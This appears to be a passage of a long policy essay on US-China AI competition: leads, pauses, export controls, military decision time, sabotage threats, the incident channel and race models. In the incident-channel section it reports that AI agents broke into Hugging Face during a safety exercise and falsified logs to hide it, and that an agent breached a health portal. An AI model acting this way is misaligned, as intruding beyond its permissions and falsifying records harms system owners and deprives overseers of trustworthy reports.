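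An American slowdown might not slow Chinese developers much at first, because a follower seven months behind still has plenty to learn from models already on the market. American companies have also made distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, harder, for example by hiding their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data distillers can collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though it expects attackers to find ways round them. If distillation stopped altogether, the American lead would grow, but an American slowdown would have less effect on China's speed, since China would already be relying on its own work.

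Theft can end a lead quickly. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished model and needs chips only to run it, not to train it. A laboratory that pauses to test a finished model therefore has to guard the weights well throughout the pause. Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic moved the main training run of its next model from November to January partly to improve security around the weights.

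Export controls could slow the follower directly. According to *The Jensen Huang Panic*, a column in the Indian newspaper Hindustan Times, Reuters has reported that renewed controls on chips and distillation were noticeably slowing Chinese progress within weeks. A few weeks is a short time to judge a policy that should mainly affect the next generation of models.

Even a two-year lead may be too short. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and that the American lead is "nowhere near that long". Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and use the time to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, he would resume as slowly as he could without losing. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published a day earlier,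 argues that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and that a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. The two disagree mainly about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, and a better estimate of the gap with China would not settle that.

### Whether the leader would spend it

In Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing". A leader that used its lead for extra tests would see it shrink, unless China was slowing down even more. Anthropic also rejects the idea that the competition has a finish line. That is probably right, but the leader then has no obvious point at which it is far enough ahead to stop.

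Politicians have so far treated the lead as something to protect. Sacks put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Trump cited the American lead in May when he called off the signing of his order on pre-release access. People who think the winner takes everything can always want a larger margin, so even a two-year lead might not change their minds.

A national lead also does not give any one company time to pause alone. Amodei says that the leading American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that stopped alone for six months would probably fall behind its domestic competitors while all of them were still ahead of China. He therefore wants companies in democratic countries to slow down together, and asks for government help with the legal obstacles. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*,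 doubt that the help will come. Leicht notes that if one major developer refused, almost as much risk would remain as before, and that Trump has shown no interest and might be able to use antitrust law against companies that coordinate.

Anthropic has nonetheless slowed some of its own work. Besides delaying the training run by at least six weeks, it has paused the general release of new frontier models, and it waits 14 days before using any newly trained model that advances the frontier in research on future models, except for safety work. Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial". Lifland estimates that they delay dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the delay. By the same modelling, the 14-day rule would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks if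 Anthropic kept it up throughout, and the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to require would delay it by about two months. These delays are short compared with a year or two, and Anthropic adopted its own measures without waiting for a longer lead over China.

Astral Codex Ten responds to doubts that the leader would give up some of its lead for safety by arguing that it wouldn't have to give up much. If the United States is one or two years ahead, safety rules would affect its position so little that it's unclear whether they would help or hurt it in the race. If so, the United States could have adopted the rules already, and the size of its lead is not the obstacle.

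Trying to get ahead may itself reduce the time available for caution. Amodei admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", but thinks a leading company has more power to draw others towards good practice, which he calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi replies that Anthropic induces others to race by racing for the lead itself. He adds that Amodei himself says a company can set an example from second place, which weakens the case for trying to be first.

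### How China responds

Measures that hold China back may also make it hurry. Export controls, for example, may push it to build its own chip industry sooner. The *Hindustan Times* column makes a similar point in defending the old policy of letting Chinese developers use advanced chips in offshore data centres, which drew their business away from China's own chip factories. Closing that route, as Anthropic wants, would return some of that business to the Chinese factories.

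Anthropic answers that the controls did not cause Beijing's large chip programmes, which began years earlier and have not closed the gap. It cites an analysis in which Huawei's production amounts to 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Others expect a shortage of chips to force Chinese laboratories to find cleverer methods. Anthropic replies that this takes many experiments, which also need chips. These are good reasons to think that China will not catch up quickly, but a laboratory that is short of chips and afraid of falling further behind may still test its models for less time.

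The Chinese government has rejected the call to slow down. Its Foreign Ministry described Amodei's proposal as "fearmongering", a response Leicht and Singer attribute partly to fierce opposition to American containment of China's economy. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which called the proposal an attempt to curb Chinese AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" and to shut China out of global AI governance. Amodei does propose chip controls alongside a slowdown, so Beijing could understand him correctly and still conclude that the plan would keep China behind.

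Chinese leaders may also see less reason to hurry. Astral Codex Ten infers from their willingness to trail by a year or two that they do not really believe in superintelligence or in AI that rapidly improves itself. If that is right, American controls are unlikely to set off a Chinese sprint towards superintelligence, but Beijing would also have little reason to slow down for a danger it doesn't believe in. This is an outsider's inference from a year ago, and Alibaba's roadmap towards superintelligence is some evidence against it. Singer thinks China's position could change once its companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

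The New Indian Express applies the formal model by Roussel and colleagues to Amodei's plan. It says the plan fits the case in which the leader pauses and the follower races to catch up. In its reading of the model, that situation ends when the follower expects more harm from a catastrophe, and cutting the follower's chip supply does not end it. It criticizes Amodei for giving three paragraphs to chips and one sentence to sharing incident data with Beijing. The model also gives Anthropic some support, because it shows that racing is hardest to avoid when the two states are nearly level.

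Anthropic expects a commanding lead to give the United States leverage over Beijing on AI governance. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also wants to use pressure, and thinks the United States should be prepared to threaten China with "throttling" to encourage a mutual pacing deal. But he thinks China will never agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, which is where Anthropic's favourable scenario would keep it. If he is right, the United States might have to offer part of its lead to get China to agree to slow down.

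## Decision time in a military crisis

Laboratories and governments measure their leads over each other in months, but leaders in a military crisis may have only minutes to decide. An intercontinental missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between the United States and China, and a president who hears that one is on its way has to decide before it lands whether to launch a response. Rivalry can shorten the time for that decision further, because each military wants forces that act faster than the other's.

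### From warning to order

Responding to a warning takes four steps: sensors detect something, analysts assess what it is, leaders choose what to do, and commanders pass on the order. A military that uses AI to assess warnings faster leaves its leaders more of the available time to choose. But a rival can also use AI to shorten the total time available, because AI can help it find targets and prepare an attack with less of the visible activity that used to give warning. AI can't make a missile fly faster, but a cyberattack needs no flight time.

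The table uses invented numbers. The defender has a window of 20 minutes if the attacker has no AI and 10 minutes if the attacker has AI. Detection takes 2 minutes and passing on the order takes 3. Analysts need 9 minutes for their assessment, or 3 with AI.

| Who uses AI | Decision window | Detection, assessment and order | Left for the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 20 minutes | 14 minutes | 6 minutes |
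| Only the defender | 20 minutes | 8 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Only the attacker | 10 minutes | 14 minutes | none |
| Both sides | 10 minutes | 8 minutes | 2 minutes |

A military that adopts AI has more time to decide whatever its rival does. It has 12 minutes instead of 6 if the rival does not adopt AI, and 2 minutes instead of none if the rival does. But if both adopt it, each has 2 minutes instead of the 6 it would have had if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma with minutes as the payoffs.

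Militaries also want speed for its own sake. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster and act before its adversaries can. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.) The American defence secretary has expressed much the same ambition with the phrase "speed wins".

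A government that expects to have no time to decide has a reason to automate the decision. Rendall and colleagues think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating launch decisions. In principle, though, automatic retaliation can also give leaders time. If they know their forces will strike back even after they are dead, they can wait to see whether a doubtful warning is real.

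The minutes that AI saves in assessing a warning help only if the assessment stays as good. Suppose that one warning in a thousand is of a real attack, and that a check confirms every real attack but also wrongly confirms one false warning in a hundred. After one confirmation, the chance that the attack is real is about 9 per cent. After a second, independent confirmation, it is about 91 per cent. Leaders who skip the second check may therefore launch on a warning that is about ten times as likely to be false as true. An AI system could run that check in seconds, but two systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake, in which case the second confirmation adds little evidence.

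*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of papers that the research organisation RAND published with Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania. In it, Sarah Kreps warns that a rare false output could drive escalation if officials trust it and let it compound through several steps of a decision. An adversary could also deliberately manipulate the system, or flood analysts with generated material, which would slow assessment. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who argued in 2018 that AI built to assume rational opponents might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided. Payne was writing about much less capable systems than today's.

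### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may want only to leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and each knows that the other may be thinking the same. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It can lead one side to attack pre-emptively and start a war that neither side wanted.

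Some simple arithmetic shows how the fear multiplies. Suppose that in a crisis each side has a 2 per cent chance of attacking for reasons of its own, such as a false alarm, and that each percentage point of fear that the rival will attack makes a side half a point more likely to strike first. A fear of 2 per cent then raises the chance of attack to 3 per cent, which raises the rival's fear in turn, and the chance settles at 4 per cent. If q is the chance that a side attacks for its own reasons and m is how strongly it reacts to fear, the result is

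p = q / (1 − m)

When q is 2 per cent, raising m from 0.8 to 0.95 raises p from 10 to 40 per cent. If m reaches 1, the fear keeps growing until somebody attacks.

Faster forces can raise both m and q. A side with little time to react to a surprise attack loses more by waiting, so m rises. European general staffs in 1914 feared mobilising second for a similar reason. Such a side also has less time to check warnings, so more false alarms get through and q rises.

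A side whose forces can survive a first strike has less reason to fear one and less need to strike early, because it could still retaliate. *The Manhattan Trap* cites a Soviet–American joint statement of 1990, which it calls the only formal agreement on strategic stability to date. The two governments meant to remove incentives for a first nuclear strike by giving priority to "highly survivable systems". Submarines and mobile missile launchers serve this purpose. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find and destroy them, or direct a missile defence that stopped the surviving missiles.

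In his paper for the RAND collection, James Fearon argues that AI as capable as people across most tasks (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) would enable neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, keep its control systems off any network, or find other ways to deliver a warhead. The attacker could never test the whole plan under real conditions, a problem that seems especially hard to get round. Even a technically astonishing attack that destroyed 95 out of 100 warheads would leave the defender with five.

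Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, leaders in a crisis might still be afraid. In the same collection, Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what decision makers believe AI can do, regardless of what it can actually do. In the arithmetic, m depends on how much leaders think they would lose by waiting, so a general who wrongly believes that the rival can find every submarine will react to fear as strongly as one who is right.

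### Attacking a rival's AI programme

A government that expects a rival's AI to undo its deterrent one day might attack the rival's AI programme before any crisis begins. Such an attack is preventive, although *The Manhattan Trap* calls it pre-emptive. Katzke and Futerman see three ways a state could race to superintelligence without much risk of provoking one. Its adversaries might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but people who favour racing assume that they do understand. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the adversaries might believe they can win themselves, in which case the leading state could lose the race.

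Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make a strategy out of this threat in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. By analogy with mutual assured destruction, they call the strategy "mutual assured AI malfunction". The argument goes roughly like this:

1. A state that built superintelligence well before others could dominate them or lose control of it, and either would endanger its rivals.
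2. The rivals can find out about such a project before it succeeds.
3. They can disrupt it, by cyberattacks on the training of the model or, if those fail, by physical attacks on data centres.
4. The state that runs the project can't protect it well enough to rule this out.
5. So states hold back from a bid for dominance, because they expect their rivals to wreck it.

If this works, it lengthens deliberation time, since nobody gains by sprinting.

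The second premise is questionable because a rival would have to detect what an AI project is for and what it can do. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in the RAND collection that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so monitoring would expose a state's military and economic secrets. Katzke and Futerman think that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI. They may be right about a giant data centre, which is hard to hide, but a photograph of the building doesn't show what the model inside can do.

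A rival may also have to act before it can confirm a breakthrough. Suppose it learns of the breakthrough three months late and needs another month to prepare its sabotage. If the project takes two years to get from the breakthrough to superintelligence, the sabotage comes in time, but if the project takes three months, the rival has to start preparing on suspicion alone. If Katzke and Futerman are right that only a very rapid leap would give a decisive advantage, a rival has the most reason to attack when it has the least time to wait for evidence.

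A government may also not know who attacked it. Mueller points out that everyone would notice a large physical strike, while a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination might stay covert. Deniability makes the threat of sabotage easier to believe, since the saboteur risks less, but it also weakens the victim's threat to retaliate. A government whose training run fails might blame the wrong country, or blame a rival for its own engineers' mistake.

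The most serious objection is that the two countries most likely to sabotage each other's programmes both have nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an adversary might judge a limited attack safer than letting the project finish, and that having non-nuclear options could make an attack more likely because they seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. The adversary could be wrong about how the victim would retaliate. The attack would also have to gain enough time to be worth the risk. Destroying a data centre would leave the engineers' knowledge and probably copies of the model intact, so the victim could start again, better protected and less willing to bargain.

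Fearon's argument also applies here. If nuclear deterrence survives AGI, a rival that develops AGI first cannot safely invade, and the first premise is much weaker. A government that accepted this would have less reason to race or to sabotage.

The possible target also has choices, which Mueller groups under denial, punishment and inducement. It can harden and conceal its facilities, threaten to retaliate, or offer transparency and shared technology so that rivals prefer to leave it alone. These options don't combine easily, because hiding data centres makes them harder to hit but also lengthens the monitoring lag and gives the rival more reason to assume the worst.

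### Whether faster development could steady relations

Kreps also worries about uncertainty, but concludes that faster development might be safer. She sees the danger in an "extended period of technological ambiguity" before AGI arrives, when states don't know what their rivals can do or where their red lines are. The longer this period lasts, the more chances states have to misjudge each other. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty led the United States and the Soviet Union into repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

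She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would read a blockade or a sanction, and to find consequences they had missed. Countries with separate systems could share protocols for stress tests and output formats without revealing their secrets. If rivals' forecasts agreed even in part, diplomats could start from the points of agreement. Officials could regain time in the way the table leaves out, by doing some of the deliberation before the warning comes.

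A shorter period of ambiguity is safer only if the faster pace doesn't raise the yearly risk of war too much. Suppose that risk is 2 per cent a year. The total risk is then about 33 per cent over 20 years and about 18 per cent over 10. But if the faster pace raises the yearly risk to 5 per cent, the total over 10 years is about 40 per cent. Halving the period helps only if the yearly risk less than doubles. Miles Brundage, who writes against unbridled competition in the same collection, thinks the pace itself causes crises because it leads companies and countries to cut corners on safety.

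The historical comparison also fits poorly with Kreps's argument. The United States had the atomic bomb in 1945 and the Soviet Union in 1949, so most of the crises she lists came after the new weapon arrived. If AI followed that pattern, reaching AGI sooner would make the dangerous years start earlier but might not reduce their number.

Her case depends most on the assumption, which she states openly, that rivals can see a moderate amount of each other's progress through signs such as published test results and the scale of training. She concedes that a state may put itself at a disadvantage if it opens up and its rival does not, and that China might see an advantage in secrecy. A fast, secret race would have both the ambiguity she fears and the haste Brundage fears.

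### Human control of military decisions

In November 2024, President Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Several other nations have given similar assurances, though Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to them. The 2024 statement covers only the decision itself, not the steps before it. Both militaries can use AI for detection and assessment, which largely determine what a leader believes when deciding.

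The understanding that Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen in November 2026 covers more kinds of force but is less definite. According to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, US Treasury Secretary Bessent described it in two ways in one interview, saying that humans should be involved in "any" military decision made with AI and also that AI should not act autonomously in "major" military actions. VOA reports that neither version appeared in a written statement after the talks. The Chinese state news agency Xinhua quoted Xi only on the general aim of keeping AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the two governments have not explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

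Even a well-defined rule would not guarantee deliberation. An officer who has two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation is involved in the decision but has little time to do anything except agree. Liao expects commanders under wartime pressure to rely on such recommendations unless their governments clearly define which decisions humans must make.

### The incident channel and the dialogue

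In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits. Their accounts match closely. The White House fact sheet, reported in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) both describe the channel and another round of talks expected by or in November.

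The summer's events illustrated the problem that the channel addresses. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. The researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says that if agents like these got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking.

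A government can warn a rival only about an incident it knows of. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July, but OpenAI did not discover until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. A week is far too long if the victim is a power grid and the rival's generals are deciding how to respond. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other and probably assign technical staff to the work.

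The rival also has to believe the message. A government that was attacking deliberately would have reason to call it an accident. In the Baliga and Sjöström model, non-binding talk can still prevent a race if hostile players are rare enough, so an unverified message may still have some value. To convince a rival during a crisis, though, the sender would probably have to share logs or other technical detail, and Triolo says the channel's durability depends on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

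They also need to settle what the channel is for. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, asks whether an "incident" means a stolen model, an intrusion that uses AI or a market crash, and who would answer at each end. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that the two sides would probably focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants both leaders to hear quickly about any incident involving the command of nuclear weapons.

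Announcements since September have included few details. After the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that nobody had said what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. When Trump and Xi met Vladimir Putin on the same trip, the three agreed only to keep discussing how to reduce nuclear risks. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, on the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網, reports that the United States and China scheduled the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November.

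Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most the U.S.-China relationship allows. He said China is not far enough behind the United States to doubt that it can catch up. Chan thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely but sees the American lead as helpful, because Trump is confident in it and therefore freer to approve the talks.

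Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the dialogue began as part of the two countries' trade negotiations. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng, both economic officials, led the first round. They can agree on how to test models and what to report, but in a crisis a message about a runaway agent would have to reach the officers assessing the warning before they finished their assessment.

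## How competition changes the level of safety each side chooses

A side that fears coming second can test for less time and take fewer precautions while it builds. How many precautions it can take without falling behind depends on how careful its rival is.

### How much safety a leader can keep

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

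A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if its enmity is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if its enmity is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, they know each other's capabilities, and the leader's is higher by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ. Its project would then succeed with a probability just under s − Δ. If the follower lets the leader win instead, it gets 1 − e with probability s. Overtaking therefore pays when

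s − Δ > s(1 − e), or more simply s > Δ/e

So the leader can keep a safety level of at most Δ/e or 1, whichever is smaller, and the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e.

With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader keeps a safety level of only 0.3, and the risk of disaster is 70 per cent. With an enmity of 0.5, it can keep 0.6, and the risk falls to 40 per cent. The follower could still win in the second case by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3, but it has no reason to, because a 30 per cent chance of getting 1 by winning is worth no more to it than a 60 per cent chance of getting 0.5 if the leader wins.

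| Capability gap (Δ) | Risk at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 | Risk at e = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% |

All of this risk comes from competition, since a team with no rival would choose complete safety and still win.

The table supports Anthropic's view that a longer lead would allow more caution. But the leader in the model turns its whole advantage into safety because it gains nothing from winning by a wider margin. A government that wants to stay as far ahead as possible would not do this. The formula also shows how trying to widen the gap could reduce safety. Suppose export controls raise the gap from 0.3 to 0.45, and the resentment they cause raises enmity from 0.5 to 0.8. The leader's safety level then falls from 0.6 to 0.56.

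A safety level of Δ/e is also the best case. A follower that expects to be beaten loses nothing by dropping its own precautions. If it dropped them all when enmity was 0.5, the leader would have to cut its safety level from 0.6 to 0.3 to stay ahead, and neither team could then do better by changing its choice alone. The risk of disaster would be 70 per cent, the same as for teams that think a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

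To see how the risk depends on the setting, Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill matters a lot compared with cutting corners. With µ = 1 and an enmity of 1, the average risk is 67 per cent for two teams and 83 per cent for five, because the best two of five tend to be closer together. If µ rises to 4, the risk for two teams falls to 23 per cent. (These figures are for teams that know each other's capabilities, and the risk is lowest when no team knows any capability, even its own.)

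The numbers in the model have no real-world units, so nobody can look up Δ or e for the United States and China. The model also assumes that every precaution slows development. Some don't, and others pay for themselves, as when customers prefer an AI system that does what they ask. The model does explain how a leader that would rather be careful can end up taking a large risk.

### An experiment with people

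In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had people play an AI race game for money. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, both players chose between safe and unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and immediately earned them more points. The game lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the points.

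The winner, but not the loser, also risked a setback that wiped out everything it had earned. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely, multiplied by a cap of 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. With a cap of 60 per cent, a winner who had played unsafely in half the rounds had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions, that people would play more safely under the 90 per cent cap than under the 60 per cent cap and that a person's taste for risk, measured by a choice among gambles before the race, would predict unsafe choices. Both predictions failed. From the second round on, the 338 participants in the main analysis chose unsafe development 56 per cent of the time under either cap. The figure was 64 per cent in the group with the 10 per cent cap, which the researchers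 added later. That difference is statistically significant in a simple comparison, but not once the analysis adjusts for the course of the game and the make-up of the groups. For example, more than two-thirds of the 10 per cent group came from South Africa, compared with under a quarter of the 60 per cent group.

People often played unsafely under the 90 per cent cap, even though two players who always did so could expect only about 7 points each, against 59 for two who were always safe. Judging by the payoffs, one reason may be that a player only has to be slightly less careful than the rival to win, and the cap makes little difference to someone who is only slightly careless. In a game of nine rounds, the expected length, a player who makes a single unsafe move against a rival who is always safe wins the whole prize instead of half of it. Allowing for the risk of a setback, that player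 can expect about 103 points under the 60 per cent cap and 99 under the 90 per cent cap. But the rival can reason in the same way, much as the follower does in the Armstrong model.

After the predictions failed, the researchers looked for other patterns and found that people were more likely to play unsafely if their opponent had just done so. The coefficient in their fullest regressions is about 0.6, enough to raise the chance of unsafe play from 50 to about 65 per cent for a player who had just played safely. But in the type of regression they had registered in advance, the coefficient is only 0.28 and narrowly misses statistical significance. That regression allows for some pairs being riskier than others throughout the game, so part of the larger figure may come from pairs in which both players were risk-takers from the start, and not from one player reacting to the other.

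The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, is weaker. When the regression includes only each player's last move and the gap between the players, those who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play unsafely. When the researchers let the effect of the gap depend on both players' last moves, being behind is associated with more unsafe play, but mainly among players whose own last move was safe. Among those who had just played unsafely, the estimates suggest that being behind is associated with less unsafe play. Several regressions were possible and the researchers registered no prediction in advance, so it would be easy to read too much into any one result.

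The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less careful, because it had no comparison group without rivals. The most important limit for AI is that a careless winner lost points but the other player didn't. An AI disaster might hit both countries, as it does in the Armstrong model.

It is unclear how a shared risk would have changed the results. It could make people more reckless, because the other player would bear part of the damage. It might also make them less willing to match an unsafe move, since doing so would add to a danger both players already faced. Researchers could test this by running the same game with a setback that wipes out both players' points, alongside a version in which people play alone.

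### Language models in the same game

Researchers might use AI models as players when experiments with people are slow and expensive. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic play the same game. Fernández Domingos and Han co-wrote the paper, so it is not an independent check of their experiment.

Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56 per cent of the time. OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano did so 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite 83 per cent. Another small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, was close to the human average at 54 per cent, but for different reasons. The opponent's previous move was by far the best predictor of a person's next move, but it was almost no help in predicting GPT-5.4-nano's.

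People also differed from one another much more than copies of the same model did. Pham and colleagues sorted the opening rounds into eleven common patterns of play, and the human participants showed all eleven. GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns, all mostly safe, in 95 per cent of cases. Claude Opus 5 played unsafely almost every time under the 10 per cent cap and almost never under the 90 per cent cap. This is roughly how two identical players should act given the payoffs, but it is very unlike what people did.

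The researchers told some of the models how cautious or bold their company's chief executive was, on a six-level scale. Moving from the most cautious description to the boldest raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. People's measured taste for risk was almost unrelated to how they played.

It is also unclear whether language models understand such a game. The researchers gave a comprehension test to a different, smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race after a move only 22 per cent of the time. The more capable models may do better, but the researchers did not give them this test.

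These results matter for Sarah Kreps's proposal that governments use AI to simulate a rival's responses, though she has far more capable systems in mind. An official who ran this race on Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite would conclude that rivals usually cut corners, but would conclude that they rarely do if the simulation used GPT-5-nano. GPT-5-nano's results would also depend heavily on how the official described the chief executive.

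### Role-playing the race

The role-playing game Intelligence Rising is somewhat closer to the rivalry between Washington and Beijing than an experiment with two anonymous players and a £2 prize. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the game between 2020 and 2024. Four teams usually play the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies. Each turn, they decide on policies and divide up their AI research, in secret if they wish. If a team reaches the most advanced level of AI and deploys it, a dice roll decides whether the system is safe, with better odds for teams that have done more safety research. Unlike in the experiment, a bad roll harms every team.

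In almost every session, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the chance to wait because of safety concerns, and no team ever took it. Many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to. The company teams spent a lot of time telling governments how important safety was, but they often put off safety work until the end or tried to get governments to pay for it.

Several teams often reached the most advanced level in the same final turn, and each then rolled separately to determine whether its system was safe. This makes an unsafe system more likely than in the Armstrong model, where only the winner's precautions count. If three teams each have a 70 per cent chance of a safe system, the chance that all three are safe is about 34 per cent.

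In quite a few sessions, the losing side attacked the leader to stop it from deploying. In a few sessions, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly, but usually at least one team secretly broke the agreement. Outcomes were better when states coordinated or when players paused before the most advanced level, which gave them time to check that the technology was safe.

The evidence consists of what three facilitators remember, with written notes on only 17 of the 43 sessions. The same three people helped design the game, ruled on unexpected moves, and wrote the paper, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge. The rules also favour some of the results. The designers built the game to show what an AI race might look like, and companies pull ahead of regulation unless the government players act early. When there is a treaty, the facilitator may ask each team privately whether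 it will comply or cheat, which is bound to make some players consider cheating. The final dice roll also has no real consequences for the players.

Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public and later paused the general release of new frontier models, which no team in the game did. These systems were less powerful than the ones at the end of the game, and the company could still use its models internally. But its decisions show that a developer with close competitors sometimes waits, so the players' unanimous refusal to wait may be partly a result of the game itself.

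### Whether a shared danger is reason enough to stop

In the Armstrong model, a disaster is the worst outcome for everyone, and the teams still run a high risk of one. But the model doesn't let them decide not to build. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states do have this choice and that self-interest favours it. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state that built it a decisive military advantage.
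2. States understand this, and they care above all about their own survival.
3. Anything that powerful would also threaten the state that built it.
4. So each state would rather have no superintelligence anywhere than build it first.
5. So each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too.

Katzke and Futerman take the first two premises from people who favour racing, to show that someone who accepts them should not want a race. They don't defend the premises. A reader who thinks the military advantage would be small can reject the argument, but then has much less reason to race.

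For the third premise, Katzke and Futerman point to the risks of an attack by a rival and of losing control of the system, and they add a danger at home. A system that could defeat any foreign army would also give the few people who controlled it power over their own country and make a coup much easier. Control might rest with a company, a project leader or part of the security services. Katzke and Futerman think a race makes this worse because the project would have to be fast and secret, leaving the public and its representatives little chance to oversee it. An American victory might therefore destroy the liberal democracy it was supposed to protect.

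If China could steal the results of an American AI project, it could easily keep up, and the United States would gain no lead. Secrecy that prevented the theft would give China more reason to attack.

These dangers are serious, but the fourth step does not automatically follow from them. The Armstrong model helps to show what is missing from the argument. Suppose that each side values a disaster at 0, winning safely at 1, and a world in which nobody builds at v. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader expects 0.6 from the race and the follower expects 0.3. If v is 0.8, both would gain by stopping. But if the follower did stop, the leader could take its time, build with complete safety and get 1, so it would break the agreement. This prisoner's dilemma arises because competition is the only source of danger in the model.

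Self-interest can sustain a moratorium only if superintelligence is dangerous even to a careful builder with no rival. If that builder faces a risk r of disaster, its expected payoff from building alone is 1 − r, so it prefers a moratorium worth v only if r is greater than 1 − v. With v at 0.8, the risk must be above 20 per cent. A government content with the status quo, with v at 0.95, would hold back if the risk were just over 5 per cent.

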